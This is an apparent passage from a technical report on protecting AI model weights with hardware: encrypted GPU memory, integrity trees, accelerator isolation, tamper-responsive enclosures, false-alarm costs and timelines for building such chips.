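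Encryption also delays every read, but this slows a GPU less than a CPU because a GPU runs thousands of threads and can work on some while others wait for memory. In *Analyzing Secure Memory Architecture for GPUs*, Yuan, Yudha and colleagues simulated an older NVIDIA design, Volta, with 868 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth and 64 AES engines. Across 14 programs, such as graph searches and fluid simulations, applying AES directly to the data slowed the GPU by an average of 1.3% when encryption took 40 clock cycles and 5.9% when it took 160.

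### Detecting altered and outdated data

Encryption alone would stop an attacker from reading weights, but not from tampering with memory. An attacker who could write to HBM through its wiring could replace a page-table entry's ciphertext with an older version, and the GPU would decrypt it to an entry that was once valid.

Authentication tags, which already protect messages on the PCIe link, would reveal altered data. However, as *SecDDR* (2022) points out for CPU memory, tags alone do not prevent replay, because an old block still matches its old tag.

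To ensure freshness, the GPU has to keep a record on the die of which data is current. Designers usually give each block a counter that increases with every write, and include the counter in the tag. An attacker could roll back the counters too, so the GPU hashes them in groups, then hashes groups of those hashes, until a single value remains that never leaves the die. This structure is called an integrity tree.

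The counters can also make encryption non-deterministic. In counter mode, the GPU encrypts the address and counter to produce a mask, then combines the mask with the data bit by bit (XOR):

ciphertext = data XOR AES(key, address and counter)

In counter mode, the same data gives a different ciphertext after each write, so an eavesdropper cannot build a dictionary like the one TEE.fail used. But if an attacker resets a counter, the GPU uses the same mask twice, and comparing the two ciphertexts reveals how the two pieces of data differ. Counter mode therefore needs the integrity tree even when the customer cares only about secrecy.

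Counters, tags and tree all take up HBM bandwidth. Yuan and colleagues' simulations show how much this matters:

| Protection | Average loss of speed |
|---|---|
| Direct encryption only | 1.3% |
| Counter mode, no integrity protection | 33.1% |
| Direct encryption with tags | 42.7% |
| Counter mode with a tree protecting the counters | 43.9% |
| Counter mode with tags and tree | 63.5% |
| Direct encryption with tags and tree | 71.9% |

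Almost all of the slowdown comes from fetching the extra data. When the researchers removed the delay of the cryptographic circuits, the GPU was hardly any faster, but with a perfect cache for the extra data it ran at nearly its unprotected speed.

Later designs fetch less security metadata. *Plutus* (Abdullah, Zhou and Awad) skips the tag when a decrypted block matches values that the GPU has recently verified, since altered ciphertext would almost never decrypt to one of those values. With two other improvements, the simulated GPU ran 16.9% faster than one with an earlier protection scheme, although the figure in the paper's conclusion is 11.7%. The energy overhead of protection fell from 36.9% to 17.8%. *Bandwidth-Efficient Secure Memory Designs for GPUs* (Yuan, 2023) reduced the average slowdown to 2.0% by compressing the counters and storing tags in the space freed by compressing the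 data.

These methods work best on repetitive data. Model weights look almost random, so a language model would probably benefit less from them. The benchmark programs in these studies also differ greatly from language models, so the reported percentages are a poor guide to what an AI company would lose.

### What tags would cost on a Rubin GPU

The amount of memory and bandwidth that tags use depends mainly on how much data each tag covers. With an 8-byte tag for every 64 bytes, 288 gigabytes of data needs 36 gigabytes of tags. If the data and tags have to share 288 gigabytes, the customer has 256 for data and the tags take the other 32. Reading the tags adds 12.5% to memory traffic. Jain and colleagues note that memory bandwidth limits the speed of language models, so a model would run about 11% slower.

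A 16-byte tag for every 4 kilobytes takes up only about 1.1 gigabytes and adds 0.4% to the traffic. But to change 64 bytes, the GPU would have to read the whole 4 kilobytes to check the old tag and compute a new one.

Large blocks suit weights, which the GPU reads in long runs and never changes while serving a model. Weights also don't need a counter for every block. Abdullah and colleagues describe how *MGX* (2020), a design for AI accelerators and similar chips, keeps one counter for a whole data structure and works out the other counters from the program's regular pattern of memory access. A GPU could keep a single on-die counter for all the weights and block writes to the weights until the session ends.

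Page tables need stricter protection, but they can be small. If the GPU used only 2-megabyte pages with 8-byte entries, a table covering 288 gigabytes would take about 1.1 megabytes and could stay on the die. The remaining data, mostly intermediate results, changes constantly. A customer worried only about theft might accept encrypting it without integrity tags, since tampering would mainly produce wrong answers.

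Dividing memory this way should avoid most of the simulated overhead, but nobody appears to have published such a design at HBM4 speeds. The evidence suggests that encrypting HBM is practical but that full freshness for every byte is not yet. NVIDIA could reasonably offer encryption first, because it directly protects weights from theft.

### Shuffling the weights instead

CloakLM, software by Jain and colleagues, is a cheaper measure that works on existing GPUs. It leaves the weights in plaintext but makes a raw copy of HBM harder to interpret by loading the layers in random order and scattering their 2-megabyte pages across physical memory. It can also move the pages again at intervals, and it fills idle PCIe capacity with dummy traffic to slow down anyone copying memory over that link.

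The researchers tested CloakLM on NVIDIA's L40S GPUs with models of 8 to 30 billion parameters. Shuffling took about 1.5 seconds per GPU and did not measurably slow the models' responses. The dummy traffic added about 1.1 seconds of loading time per gigabyte. The researchers rebuilt up to 11 gigabytes of an unprotected Llama model from a raw memory copy in about eight hours, but could not rebuild even 64 megabytes in the same time when CloakLM was used. The dummy traffic also increased the time needed to copy 48 gigabytes over PCIe from 45 seconds to more than 8 minutes.

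These results probably overstate the protection, because the test attack tried arrangements of pages until one gave the right output. Even 64 megabytes contains 32 pages, which have about 2.6 × 10^35 possible orders. A better attack could work out the order in parts, because each page still holds about a million 16-bit weights in sequence and a thief could test which pages fit together. If the model was adapted from a public one, the thief could match each page to the original.

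A complete copy of HBM would probably also contain the page tables, which record where each page was moved. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who can read this mapping defeats the defense, and they aim to make theft harder rather than guarantee secrecy. CloakLM is worth using where its overhead is low, but a state could probably reverse the shuffling.

### Randomizing the CPU's memory encryption

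Counter mode would also stop the dictionary attacks on the CPU side. Intel's early SGX processors used it, with a 56-bit counter for every 64 bytes. According to *MGX*, the counters added 11% to both storage and bandwidth. For a terabyte of memory, they would take up about 110 gigabytes. Intel later avoided this overhead by switching to deterministic encryption, which needs no counters. AMD's SEV also uses deterministic encryption.

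Newer layouts need much less space. In Yuan and colleagues' design, 128 neighboring blocks share one large counter, and each block also has its own 7-bit counter. The counters take up 1/128 as much space as the data, or about 8 gigabytes per terabyte. They still use bandwidth, because the CPU has to fetch and verify any that are not in its cache.

*SecDDR* proposes protecting the link instead of the stored data. If a chip on the memory module shared a key with the CPU, the two could count messages, as the two ends of an encrypted PCIe link do, and no block would need its own counter. But the memory module would then have to be trustworthy, and an attacker might replace or probe it.

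Smaller changes would protect the most valuable secrets sooner. A CPU could sign its attestation evidence in a separate security processor that keeps its keys on the chip. It could also reserve a small region of strongly encrypted memory for customers' own keys. These changes would have prevented TEE.fail's theft of Intel's attestation key without slowing the rest of memory. Customers would still have to move every sensitive key into the small region, including keys handled by libraries they did not write.

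### Removing the CPU from the chain of trust

Better CPU encryption would still leave the GPU's security dependent on the CPU. Combining the CPU and GPU attestation reports does not help once an attacker has the CPU's key. The alternative is for the model's owner to communicate directly with the accelerator.

Dhar, Thorens and colleagues (2024), in *Ascend-CC*, built such a system at Huawei's Zurich research center and ETH Zurich. They modified the firmware of the Ascend 910A, Huawei's AI accelerator, without changing the hardware. Everything on the host is untrusted, including the CPU. The system works as follows:

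1. The owner of the model agrees on a secret key with the accelerator, which proves its identity and reports which firmware it is running. The user whose data the model will process does the same separately.
2. The owner encrypts the weights and the compiled programs that process them. The host copies the ciphertext into the accelerator's HBM.
3. When the host starts the model, the accelerator cuts off the host's access to that memory and confirms that it has done so.
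4. The accelerator checks that the programs are unaltered and that the host has queued them in the approved order.
5. It decrypts the weights inside HBM and runs the model.
6. It encrypts the output with the user's key, and only then lets the host read it.

This defeats the relay attack. An attacker could still pass the owner's messages to a genuine accelerator in another building, but only that accelerator would have the key, so only a protected chip could decrypt the weights.

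With inputs of 2,000 tokens, Ascend-CC slowed a 125-million-parameter model by 0.9% and Llama models of 7 to 13 billion parameters generally by less than 0.1%. With inputs of only 50 tokens, it slowed the small model by 16%. Ascend-CC decrypts the weights only once, but it uses four general-purpose cores that together process at most 6.1 gigabytes per second. At that speed, filling a Rubin GPU's 288 gigabytes would take at least 47 seconds.

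Dhar and colleagues say that a cloud provider with physical access cannot compromise an Ascend-CC device, because everything entering and leaving it is encrypted. This argument is convincing for a PCIe interposer, but it doesn't hold for someone who opens the package, because Ascend-CC leaves the decrypted weights in HBM. The design also assumes that nobody can extract the chip's fused root key, and its threat model excludes side channels.

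Ascend-CC would also need more work before it could run a frontier model. Each model tested fit on one accelerator, but a 70-billion-parameter model would not, so a practical version would have to encrypt the links between chips. Work that a CVM does today would also have to move elsewhere. For example, Dhar and colleagues suggest that a browser extension could convert the user's text into tokens before encrypting it.

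### Who controls the accelerator's memory?

On NVIDIA's GPUs, as Gu and colleagues describe, the driver in the CVM holds the session keys, so an attacker who takes over the CVM can copy data out of the GPU and decrypt it.

The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues would make the accelerator enforce its own isolation. SC-49 requires the accelerator to block the host from regions with sensitive data, in a way that even privileged host software cannot override. SC-8(1) requires encryption on every link between accelerators. It also requires the same order of operations as Ascend-CC, in which the accelerator cuts off the host before decrypting and finishes encrypting before restoring access. Thiergart and colleagues say that Blackwell falls short because its memory isolation and code verification depend on the CPU's TEE.

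Isolation does not protect the weights if the host can run a program that copies them into the model's output. A third requirement, SI-7(15), therefore extends signature checks from firmware to every program that runs on the accelerator. Signatures on individual programs may not be enough, because an attacker could leak data by running approved operations in an unapproved order.

As a remedy, the draft suggests that the firmware could verify the whole sequence, as Ascend-CC does, or the developer could merge the operations into larger programs and check that these cannot leak data. The second option doesn't need the chipmaker's help, but it is more work for developers. Both options suit a finished model that runs the same programs all day much better than research, where the code changes constantly.

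### Strengthening the root of trust

All these protections depend on firmware, so an attacker who gets past the startup checks with a well-timed fault can switch them off. Petrie and Aarne describe the common defense of repeating important steps, one after another or in parallel, and comparing the results. They also suggest running three security processors from different manufacturers and acting on the majority result. This would protect against a fault in one processor or a backdoor in one supplier's design, though it would add three suppliers to the chip's production.

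Limiting the number of attempts would make repeated checks much more effective. Suppose a fault gets past one check 0.2% of the time and the chip locks itself permanently after 1,000 failures. An attacker would have an 86% chance of getting past a single check, but only about a 0.4% chance of getting past two independent ones. The chip would have to record each attempt as a failure before running the check and remove the record only after a pass. Otherwise an attacker could cut the power before the chip recorded the failure. The extra circuits would be tiny compared with the rest of a GPU.

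Sensors can detect the physical disturbances that attacks cause. Petrie and Aarne list sensors for radiation, voltage glitches, lasers, temperature and the rate of temperature change, and recommend spreading them out so that no single sensor is a point of failure. A sensor for rapid cooling would help against the Chypothermia attack, in which researchers froze chips until the circuits that monitored the clock stopped working. The sensor would have to trigger erasure while the chip was still warm enough to respond, so its designers would need to test it far outside the normal operating range.

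The fused identity key needs a different kind of protection, because an attacker with a microscope might read it from an unpowered chip. A physically unclonable function (PUF) avoids storing the key, so the attacker would find none there. In a common version, the chip reads the pattern of ones and zeros that its memory cells settle into when power comes on. Tiny manufacturing differences make this pattern unique to each chip, and the chip derives its key from the pattern.

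PUFs would not stop every attack on the key. Petrie and Aarne point out that while the chip is regenerating a key, the key passes through wires and registers that an attacker could probe or read with a laser. Some PUFs can generate many different keys, so the chip need not expose the same one repeatedly. But the chip still needs the same key every time it decrypts data encrypted with that key. It would also still need its startup checks, because an attacker who ran malicious code early enough could use the key as the real firmware does.

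The SL5 draft does not require this change. Its control on keys, SC-28(3), calls for a dedicated secure element that the host cannot access, and gives fused keys as an example of a suitable identity. A chip could meet the requirement and still be vulnerable to an attacker who can read fuses in a laboratory.

### Protecting the compute die

The compute cores have to work on decrypted weights, so memory encryption cannot protect the weights completely. If the HBM were encrypted, attackers would target the die instead. An H100's main cache is much smaller than its HBM, so an attacker who could read only the cache would need at least 1,600 perfect snapshots, each with different weights, to cover the whole memory.

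The encryption key would be a much better target. A thief who had recorded the encrypted HBM traffic could decrypt all of it with one key, and that key, or values derived from it, would be in hundreds of AES engines across the die. Designers could limit the damage by giving each memory channel its own key. Encryption would still be a large improvement, because the thief would have to both tap the package and read the die, and nobody has publicly done either on an AI accelerator.

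Thiergart and colleagues recognize this limit. Under SR-9 in their draft, an accelerator needs tamper protection wherever confidential data is in plaintext, including both the compute cores and the root of trust. Today's designs leave data in HBM unencrypted, so encrypting it would shrink the area to protect. SR-9(1) extends anti-tamper measures to design and manufacture, since a backdoor built into the chip could bypass the other protections. The draft lets each organization choose its mechanisms.

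Some small security chips have a mesh of fine wires in their top metal layer, which works like the mesh around an HSM. On an accelerator, the mesh would have to share that layer with the power supply and thousands of connections to the silicon interposer, and it would cover only the front of the die. The easiest optical access is through the back, where the heat also leaves. Petrie and Aarne note that any barrier between the chip and its cooler would have to be very thin and conduct heat very well. Some of the newest manufacturing processes put power wiring on the back of the chip, which may partly block a laser, but chipmakers did not design it as a security feature.

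The chip's response to an alarm matters as much as the sensor. Petrie and Aarne describe antifuses, tiny links that a high voltage connects permanently, which could disable a chip for good if designers spread thousands or millions of them through it. Their main aim is to stop owners from breaking promises about how they will use the chip. Erasing the keys is enough to protect weights, and it costs much less when the alarm is false. In a cluster of 100,000 GPUs, one false alarm per GPU every ten years would mean about 27 a day. If each alarm erased only the memory and session keys, staff would have to reload about 27 GPUs a day. If each one destroyed a $40,000 GPU, the operator would lose about $1.1 million a day.

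## Could accelerators be sealed in tamper-responsive enclosures?

Even a redesigned accelerator would hold weights in plaintext in its computing circuits. A tamper-responsive enclosure like an HSM's could protect those circuits too, but a rack of AI accelerators is harder to seal because it gives off more than 100 kilowatts of heat and its parts fail regularly. Nobody appears to have published a working enclosure for accelerators, so the case for one depends on designs, tests with ordinary computers and the record of HSMs.

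### Where the wall could run

Petrie and Aarne describe enclosures around a single chip, a circuit board, a server tray, a rack or even an entire data center. Data can stay in plaintext inside the enclosure, but the hardware has to encrypt everything that enters or leaves. A larger enclosure therefore needs less encryption, but it contains more parts that can fail and more for an intruder to steal. The table uses NVIDIA's Blackwell NVL72 rack, whose trays each hold four GPUs and two CPUs.

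| Boundary | Plaintext inside | What crosses the wall | Repairs | Lost in one alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip package | GPU die and HBM | Power, heat, encrypted PCIe and NVLink | Replace the package | 1 GPU |
| Board | GPU die and HBM | Power, coolant or air, encrypted PCIe and NVLink | Replace the board | 1 or 2 GPUs |
| Server tray | GPUs, CPUs and the links between them | Power, coolant, encrypted NVLink, network fibers | Swap the tray | 4 GPUs |
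| Rack | GPUs, CPUs and all NVLink traffic | More than 100 kilowatts of power and heat, network fibers | Open, repair and reseal | 72 GPUs |
| Room | Everything in the racks | Power, coolant, fibers and staff | As today | Hundreds or thousands of GPUs |

An enclosure around the package could protect the chip from the factory onward, and an attacker would probably need a tool such as a focused ion beam to get through it. But it would leave exposed the CPU's memory bus, which TEE.fail attacked successfully. A board-level enclosure would also cover the voltage regulators. An attacker outside it could disturb only the board's main supply, and the regulators would smooth out those disturbances, so voltage attacks on the startup checks should become harder.

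The tray is the smallest unit that contains the CPUs and their memory. If it were sealed, an attacker would have to break the seal before inserting a bus interposer. Technicians already replace whole trays, and Blackwell can encrypt the NVLink traffic that leaves them.

A sealed rack would be much harder to maintain. At the rate Meta saw while training Llama 3, 72 GPUs would have six or seven GPU or memory faults a year, compared with one every two to three years for a tray. Petrie and Aarne suggest installing spare accelerators so the rack can keep working after a few failures. If one fault in ten permanently disabled a GPU, a rack would lose two or three GPUs in four years, and six spares would be enough about 98% of the time. Pumps, switches and power supplies would need spares too. The approach suits the NVL72, where every GPU connects through central switches, better than Google's TPU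 systems, where chips form a grid and one failed chip disrupts the routes between others.

A wall around a room does not help against a hostile operator, because the operator's staff work inside it. Racks have a similar problem if they are closed and inspected in the operator's building, because the operator could seal a probe in with the GPUs. A manufacturer could seal a package or a tray at the factory. The tray looks like the best compromise, since it encloses the CPU and can arrive sealed without making every repair a security event.

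### How an enclosure detects an intruder

The oldest method is the conductive mesh that HSMs use. It is fast and well proven but hard to extend to large boxes. An ordinary rack has a surface of about 9 square meters, so a single layer of lines 1 millimeter apart would need about 9 kilometers of conductor. *Anti-Tamper Radio* (Staat, Tobisch and colleagues, 2021) adds that a mesh is intricate to manufacture and cannot be opened and resealed.

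Another approach is to make the wall itself a physically unclonable function (PUF), so that the key comes from the electrical properties of a mesh embedded in it. The procedure works as follows:

1. At startup, a circuit inside the enclosure measures the mesh and computes a key from the result.
2. The key decrypts the secrets the device needs, such as its identity key.
3. If someone has drilled through the wall, the measurements differ, the computed key is wrong and the secrets stay unreadable.
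4. Once the device is running, the circuit keeps monitoring the mesh and erases the key if anything changes.

The enclosure needs no battery while it is switched off, which makes it useful for shipping. But Petrie and Aarne warn that computing the key can take seconds, while some attacks require a response within milliseconds. The continuous monitoring in the fourth step is therefore essential. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) recommends research on such enclosures, but notes that most work on hardware security has dealt with low-power devices such as smart cards. Existing defenses have had little testing on chips that draw hundreds of watts.

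Radio sensing has the most detailed public test results. Two antennas inside a metal case send and receive a signal, which bounces off everything in the case on its way. Inserting or moving an object changes the pattern. Staat and colleagues measured the signal's strength at 500 frequencies between 2 and 9 gigahertz and compared each reading b with a reference a from when the case was known to be intact:

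d = 1 − 2ab / (a² + b²)

The result, d, is 0 if the readings are equal and 0.2 if one is twice the other. The system averages d over all frequencies and raises an alarm when the average passes a threshold.

A robot then pushed metal needles through holes in the lid to simulate an attacker's probe. In an empty aluminum box, the system detected a needle 0.1 millimeters thick once it was 16 millimeters inside. A harder test ran for ten days on a server whose processor load alternated between idle and full. The researchers used a short training period to find the noisiest 30% of frequencies and ignored them. With a laboratory instrument, they detected a 1-millimeter needle at 114 to 116 of 117 positions. With radio chips that cost less than $5, they detected it at 90 to 108 positions.

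These results cover only the part of the server that the antennas could sense well. About three in ten of the 170 positions the needle could reach were outside the test, and protecting them would take more antennas. Sensitivity also falls near the walls, so the underside of a circuit board mounted close to the bottom of a case would be a natural place to attack. The tests did not include a plastic needle carrying a very thin wire, which would disturb the signal much less than a metal one.

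For accelerators, the main advantage of radio-based tamper detection is that staff can open the case, make a repair and record a new reference. The customer has to trust whoever records it, just as when the enclosure was first closed.

### Fans, pumps and 100 kilowatts of heat

Shaygan Tabar, Elders-Boll and colleagues (2025), in *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection*, tested how much a fan disturbs radio sensing. They used a desktop computer and a needle 0.3 millimeters thick. They limited the radio band to 20 megahertz because a band of several gigahertz could interfere with other radio services. They also installed a panel of 64 small reflectors that software can switch to change how the waves bounce.

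| Condition | False alarms | Missed needles |
|---|---|---|
| Fan off | 0% | 24% |
| Fan on, same threshold | 83% | 7% |
| Fan on, higher threshold | 0% | 77% |
| Fan on, reflectors adjusted to cancel its effect | 2.4% | 20% |
| Fan on, reflectors adjusted and threshold reset | 0% | 23% |

The panel almost eliminated the fan's effect, but the system still missed more than a fifth of the needles. With the wider 7-gigahertz band and no fan running, it missed none in the same computer. The earlier server test succeeded with fans running because the system could choose from thousands of megahertz.

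The reflectors also protect against an attacker who has built an exact copy of the computer. The attacker could use the copy to learn how a needle changes the signal, then transmit a second signal that cancels the change. If the reflectors keep switching to settings the attacker does not know, the canceling signal is wrong. Shaygan Tabar and colleagues found that fewer than 10% of such attacks succeeded against switching reflectors at the best frequencies.

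Heat is a bigger obstacle than fans. Petrie and Aarne put a Blackwell GPU's output at up to 1,200 watts. At that output, the 72 GPUs in a rack give off about 86 kilowatts, and the rack's other parts bring the total above 100. If water warms by 10 °C as it passes through, removing 100 kilowatts takes about 2.4 liters per second, which requires a pipe roughly 4 centimeters wide. A plain opening that wide would let an attacker insert tools.

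For air cooling, Petrie and Aarne suggest filling the opening with metal-coated foam that leaves no straight path into the enclosure, and using radio to check the foam's shape. For liquid cooling, they suggest either a similar barrier in the pipe or a closed loop inside the enclosure. The loop would pass its heat to the building's water through a heat exchanger in the enclosure wall. The closed loop seems safer because no fluid crosses the wall, but each enclosure would need its own pump, which could fail.

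The operator would still control the cooling water outside the enclosure and could send in much colder fluid to chill the memory before breaking the seal, so the enclosure would need temperature sensors that trigger erasure in time.

Nobody appears to have tested radio sensing in a GPU server or a liquid-cooled rack. Coolant in flexible hoses would absorb radio waves, and pump vibration would add noise. The metal trays in a rack would also block signals, so each tray would probably need its own antennas. These problems look solvable with engineering, but the existing tests cannot show how well a rack-sized system would work.

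### False alarms across 100,000 GPUs

An enclosure that erases secrets has to be right almost all the time. O'Gara and colleagues point out that even a small rate of false alerts would disrupt training in a cluster of thousands of chips. Suppose a company has N GPUs, g in each enclosure, and each enclosure has a false alarm with probability r in a year. The company has N/g enclosures and expects r·N/g alarms a year. Each one interrupts g GPUs, so the total is r·N, whatever the size of the enclosure. With 100,000 GPUs and a 1% rate:

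| Enclosure | Number of enclosures | False alarms a year | GPUs interrupted a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single GPU | 100,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Tray of 4 | 25,000 | 250 | 1,000 |
| Rack of 72 | 1,389 | 14 | 1,000 |

The totals are equal only if each GPU works independently. When GPUs share a job, one alarm can stop them all, so fewer, larger enclosures are better. If Meta had sealed each of its 16,384 GPUs in its own enclosure during the 54 days of Llama 3 training, false alarms would have added about 24 interruptions to the 220 caused by faulty GPUs and memory. With rack enclosures, Meta would have had an average of one false alarm every 160 days.

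But a rack enclosure would probably have more false alarms than a small one, because it has more surface, more moving parts and more connections through its walls. If its annual false alarm rate were 10% instead of 1%, the company would have 139 alarms a year, affecting 10,000 GPUs.

Even a false-alarm rate of 1% per enclosure per year is a demanding target. The radio system takes about a quarter of a second per measurement, and Staat and colleagues averaged ten measurements for each tamper check, so it makes one check every 2.5 seconds, or 12.6 million a year. To stay below one false alarm per 100 years, fewer than one check in a billion could be wrong. The ten-day test had no false alarms, but they had set the threshold to produce none. A convincing test would need about 300 enclosure-years without a false alarm, such as 300 sealed servers running for a year. If the true rate were 1%, such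 a test would produce three false alarms on average and finish without any only 5% of the time.

The cost of each alarm depends on what the enclosure destroys. If it erases only the model, reloading is cheap, but if it erases the identity key, the manufacturer may have to reseal the unit and issue a new key. If it destroys the chip, a 1% annual alarm rate adds 4% to the hardware cost over four years. Petrie and Aarne guess that developers would accept 1 to 2% in ordinary circumstances and 5% if a regulation required it. Destroying chips is therefore hard to justify when the aim is only to keep weights secret.

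Saboteurs could also trigger the tamper response on purpose. Staat and colleagues note that jamming the radio would trigger it, so a thief would gain nothing by jamming. That might be enough for a rival who only wanted to stop a training run, although the metal case would block much of the jamming signal.

### What an alarm can erase in time

After an alarm, the enclosure should first clear the session keys for PCIe and NVLink and the key that encrypts the CPU's memory. These keys are small and sit in on-chip registers, so clearing them takes far less than a millisecond.

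Today's GPUs store their identity key in fuses, which the enclosure could not erase, so an attacker could still try to extract the key. A new design could store the identity key only in encrypted form and derive the decryption key from physical properties of the enclosure wall. Breaking the wall would then leave the GPU unable to prove its identity.

When the enclosure detects tampering, the GPU should overwrite the weights in HBM rather than wait for them to fade, because an attacker could chill the memory to slow the fading and nobody has published how long its contents last. Overwriting a B200's memory takes 22 milliseconds and would use about 22 joules at 1,000 watts, which a capacitor inside the enclosure could supply if the attacker cut the power.

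Overwriting the HBM works only if the GPU can still execute commands, which it can't if the attacker has stopped its clock. If the GPU encrypted its HBM, a small separate circuit could erase the key even with the clock stopped. The enclosure and memory encryption therefore work much better together than either does alone.

Detection is likely to take longer than erasure. A radio check every 2.5 seconds is fast enough to stop someone who needs minutes to attach probes to a GPU package, but too slow for an explosive or a very fast drill. A mesh is better suited to fast attacks, so the two methods complement each other. The monitoring circuit also needs constant power. Staat and colleagues say that it must treat even a brief loss of power as tampering, because someone could have altered it during the outage, so a dead battery would cause a false alarm.

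The customer also has to find out about the alarm. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each accelerator regularly send a signal that all is well. If the signal stops, the customer should stop sending weights to that machine until someone has investigated.

### Three proposals

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes sealing one or more AI chips together with a "guarantee processor", a small chip that inspects all data and instructions going in and out. The main purpose is to let AI developers prove how they use their chips, for instance under an international treaty. Tampering would erase the secrets on both the AI chips and the guarantee processor, including the key that signs the proofs. Optionally, it would also permanently disable the AI chips, so that a country could not break the seal and keep using them.

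Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a government research funder, commissioned the work, which includes a technical report by Petrie and Aarne. They recommend starting with a tamper-evident enclosure built from existing seals and cameras, and expect companies to develop stronger enclosures to protect model weights. Evidence of tampering can reveal that a country has cheated on a treaty, but it comes too late to protect weights. Petrie and Aarne think states can probably defeat the best enclosures available today, although they cannot estimate the cost per device. This is informed judgment, since nobody has publicly broken the current Level 4 devices from IBM or Private Machines, the two companies they list as selling them.

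Private Machines' products show that something the size of a server can be sealed. NIST's *Certificate #3932* describes the company's ENFORCER R1 as having a Level 4 enclosure that immediately erases the module's secrets if someone tampers with it. HashiCorp's partner page *Private Machines* calls another model, the SRX1, the first cloud-ready server certified at FIPS 140-2 Level 4 and says that it protects data "even with physical access". That page is marketing copy, and Private Machines has published little about how the enclosure works.

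The certified R1 manages encryption keys, which produces far less heat than running a large AI model. It is therefore good evidence that servers can be sealed, but weak evidence that accelerators can. Its certificate is also under the older standard. sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry* lists a successor, the ENFORCER R2, as awaiting review under FIPS 140-3 in September 2025.

The most ambitious proposal is the secure weight module, which *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) describes as a sealed device that stores a model's weights and does all the computation on them. It would have no operating system, driver or general-purpose instructions. It would receive prompts and return answers, and the hardware would block almost everything else. Fixed connections would link write-once storage for the weights to a separate area for inputs and results, so that no command could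 copy weights into the output. A separate circuit would check that the chip performs only permitted operations.

This design removes much of the software that users of confidential computing have to trust today. It would also be simpler than a normal GPU, which might let engineers prove mathematically that parts of it are secure. Like signed programs, it would suit running a finished model much better than research or training.

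Fourteen experts from industry, government and civil society rated candidate projects for the agenda, and the module came eighth in importance. It scored only 0.03 on cost-effectiveness, compared with 1.74 for developing ways to audit AI companies. The two scored almost the same on importance, so the difference comes from the effort required and the number of groups already working on each. The experts therefore seem to agree that the module would be valuable, but not that it should come first.

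The module's size could be a serious problem. Gekker and colleagues describe storing the weights in on-chip memory, but a one-terabyte model would fill 20,000 caches the size of an H100's. A practical module would probably need HBM inside the enclosure, or many chips with encrypted links between them. It would then face most of the same cooling and repair problems as a sealed tray or rack. Firmware updates are also difficult, because they change the measurements that customers check to confirm the device is genuine.

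Even a perfect enclosure would have to let the model's answers out. An attacker could ask a very large number of questions and train a copy on the answers, a technique called distillation. Gekker and colleagues suggest limiting the detail in each answer, adding noise and watching for suspicious patterns of questions, but they regard the problem as unsolved for many uses. Distillation produces an imitation of the model, not its weights, so the enclosure would still protect the exact weights, but that protection is worth less if the imitation is good.

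## How long would tamper-resistant accelerators take to build and deploy?

An accelerator with encrypted memory and a tamper-responsive enclosure is unlikely to reach customers before late 2030. Guarded buildings and proofs of a machine's location could be ready two or three years earlier, and sealed enclosures for existing GPUs would probably arrive between the two. These dates assume work starts at the beginning of 2027 and combine known durations for some steps with estimates for the others.

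### The steps for a new chip

A chip project takes as long as its critical path, the longest chain of steps that each depend on the one before. Shortening any other step does not make the project finish sooner. An important date on the path is tapeout, when the final design goes to the factory. The table gives a fast and a slow case, in months, for one large AI developer to get enough new accelerators to run its most sensitive model.

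| Step | Fast | Slow | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing requirements | 6 | 12 | SL5 Task Force: a year to a first draft |
| Architecture and design, up to tapeout | 24 | 36 | Estimate; 18 months for a startup's smaller chip |
| Manufacture, packaging and first shipments | 12 | 26 | NVIDIA's Rubin: 12 to 14 months; the slow case adds a one-year slip |
| Physical attack testing | Overlaps | 6 | Estimate |
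| Making the security features ready for customers | Overlaps | 9 | NVIDIA's H100 |
| Certification | Overlaps | Overlaps | One to two years, estimated partly from IBM's 4758 |
| Production ramp and installation | 3 | 12 | Estimate, based on Rubin's first quarter of sales |
| Total | 45 | 101 | |

Building and deploying tamper-resistant accelerators would take until about September 2030 in the fast case and 2035 in the slow case. The delays in the slow case are unlikely to all happen, so a date around 2032 is more plausible than 2035.

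Work on agreeing requirements has already begun. The SL5 Task Force, which produced the draft by Thiergart and colleagues, started in March 2025 and published version 0.1 a year later. The draft names the features an accelerator needs but leaves tamper protection to each organization. A chip designer would need more detail, such as how long the chip should withstand a laboratory attack.

Design is the longest step and the hardest for outsiders to time, because companies don't announce when they start. Synopsys' *Creating an AI Accelerator Chip in 18 Months with Neuchips* describes a startup that built an accelerator for recommendation systems. Meta had called for such hardware in 2019, and the finished design taped out about three years later, in 2022. Synopsys sells chip design services, so it probably chose a quick example, and a leading GPU is far more complicated.

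The time from tapeout to delivery is better documented, and was 12 to 14 months for NVIDIA's Rubin platform. TrendForce's *Jensen Huang Visits Taiwan as Rubin Trial Production Nears* (August 2025) relayed a report that all six Rubin chips had taped out, with trial production due that October and a final design by March 2026. NVIDIA confirmed on an earnings call the same month that the chips were in the factory, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA confirms next-gen Rubin AI GPUs with HBM4 are in the fab*. When NVIDIA reported results for the quarter ending October 25, 2026, it announced that the Vera Rubin rack had shipped.

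Changes to the package or the rack can add a lot of time. NVIDIA planned a new rack called Kyber for Rubin Ultra, a larger version of Rubin due in 2027. Kyber has reportedly slipped to 2028, which the analyst firm SemiAnalysis blames on a large circuit board inside the rack (James 2026, *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028*). NVIDIA has not confirmed the delay, and said its roadmap was intact without addressing the rumor (Shilov 2026, *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin*). According to Schilling, in *Probleme beim Packaging*, packaging problems also led NVIDIA to drop a version of Rubin Ultra with four compute dies. A tamper-responsive enclosure would change the same parts of the product, so it is reasonable to allow for a one-year slip.

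### Testing and certification

No public example shows how long a serious physical attack test of an accelerator takes. Testing could overlap with production if the laboratory got early samples. Rubin's reported schedule left about five months between trial production and the final design, long enough to find and fix some flaws. If a flaw in the silicon were found later, the company would have to revise the chip and repeat part of its manufacture.

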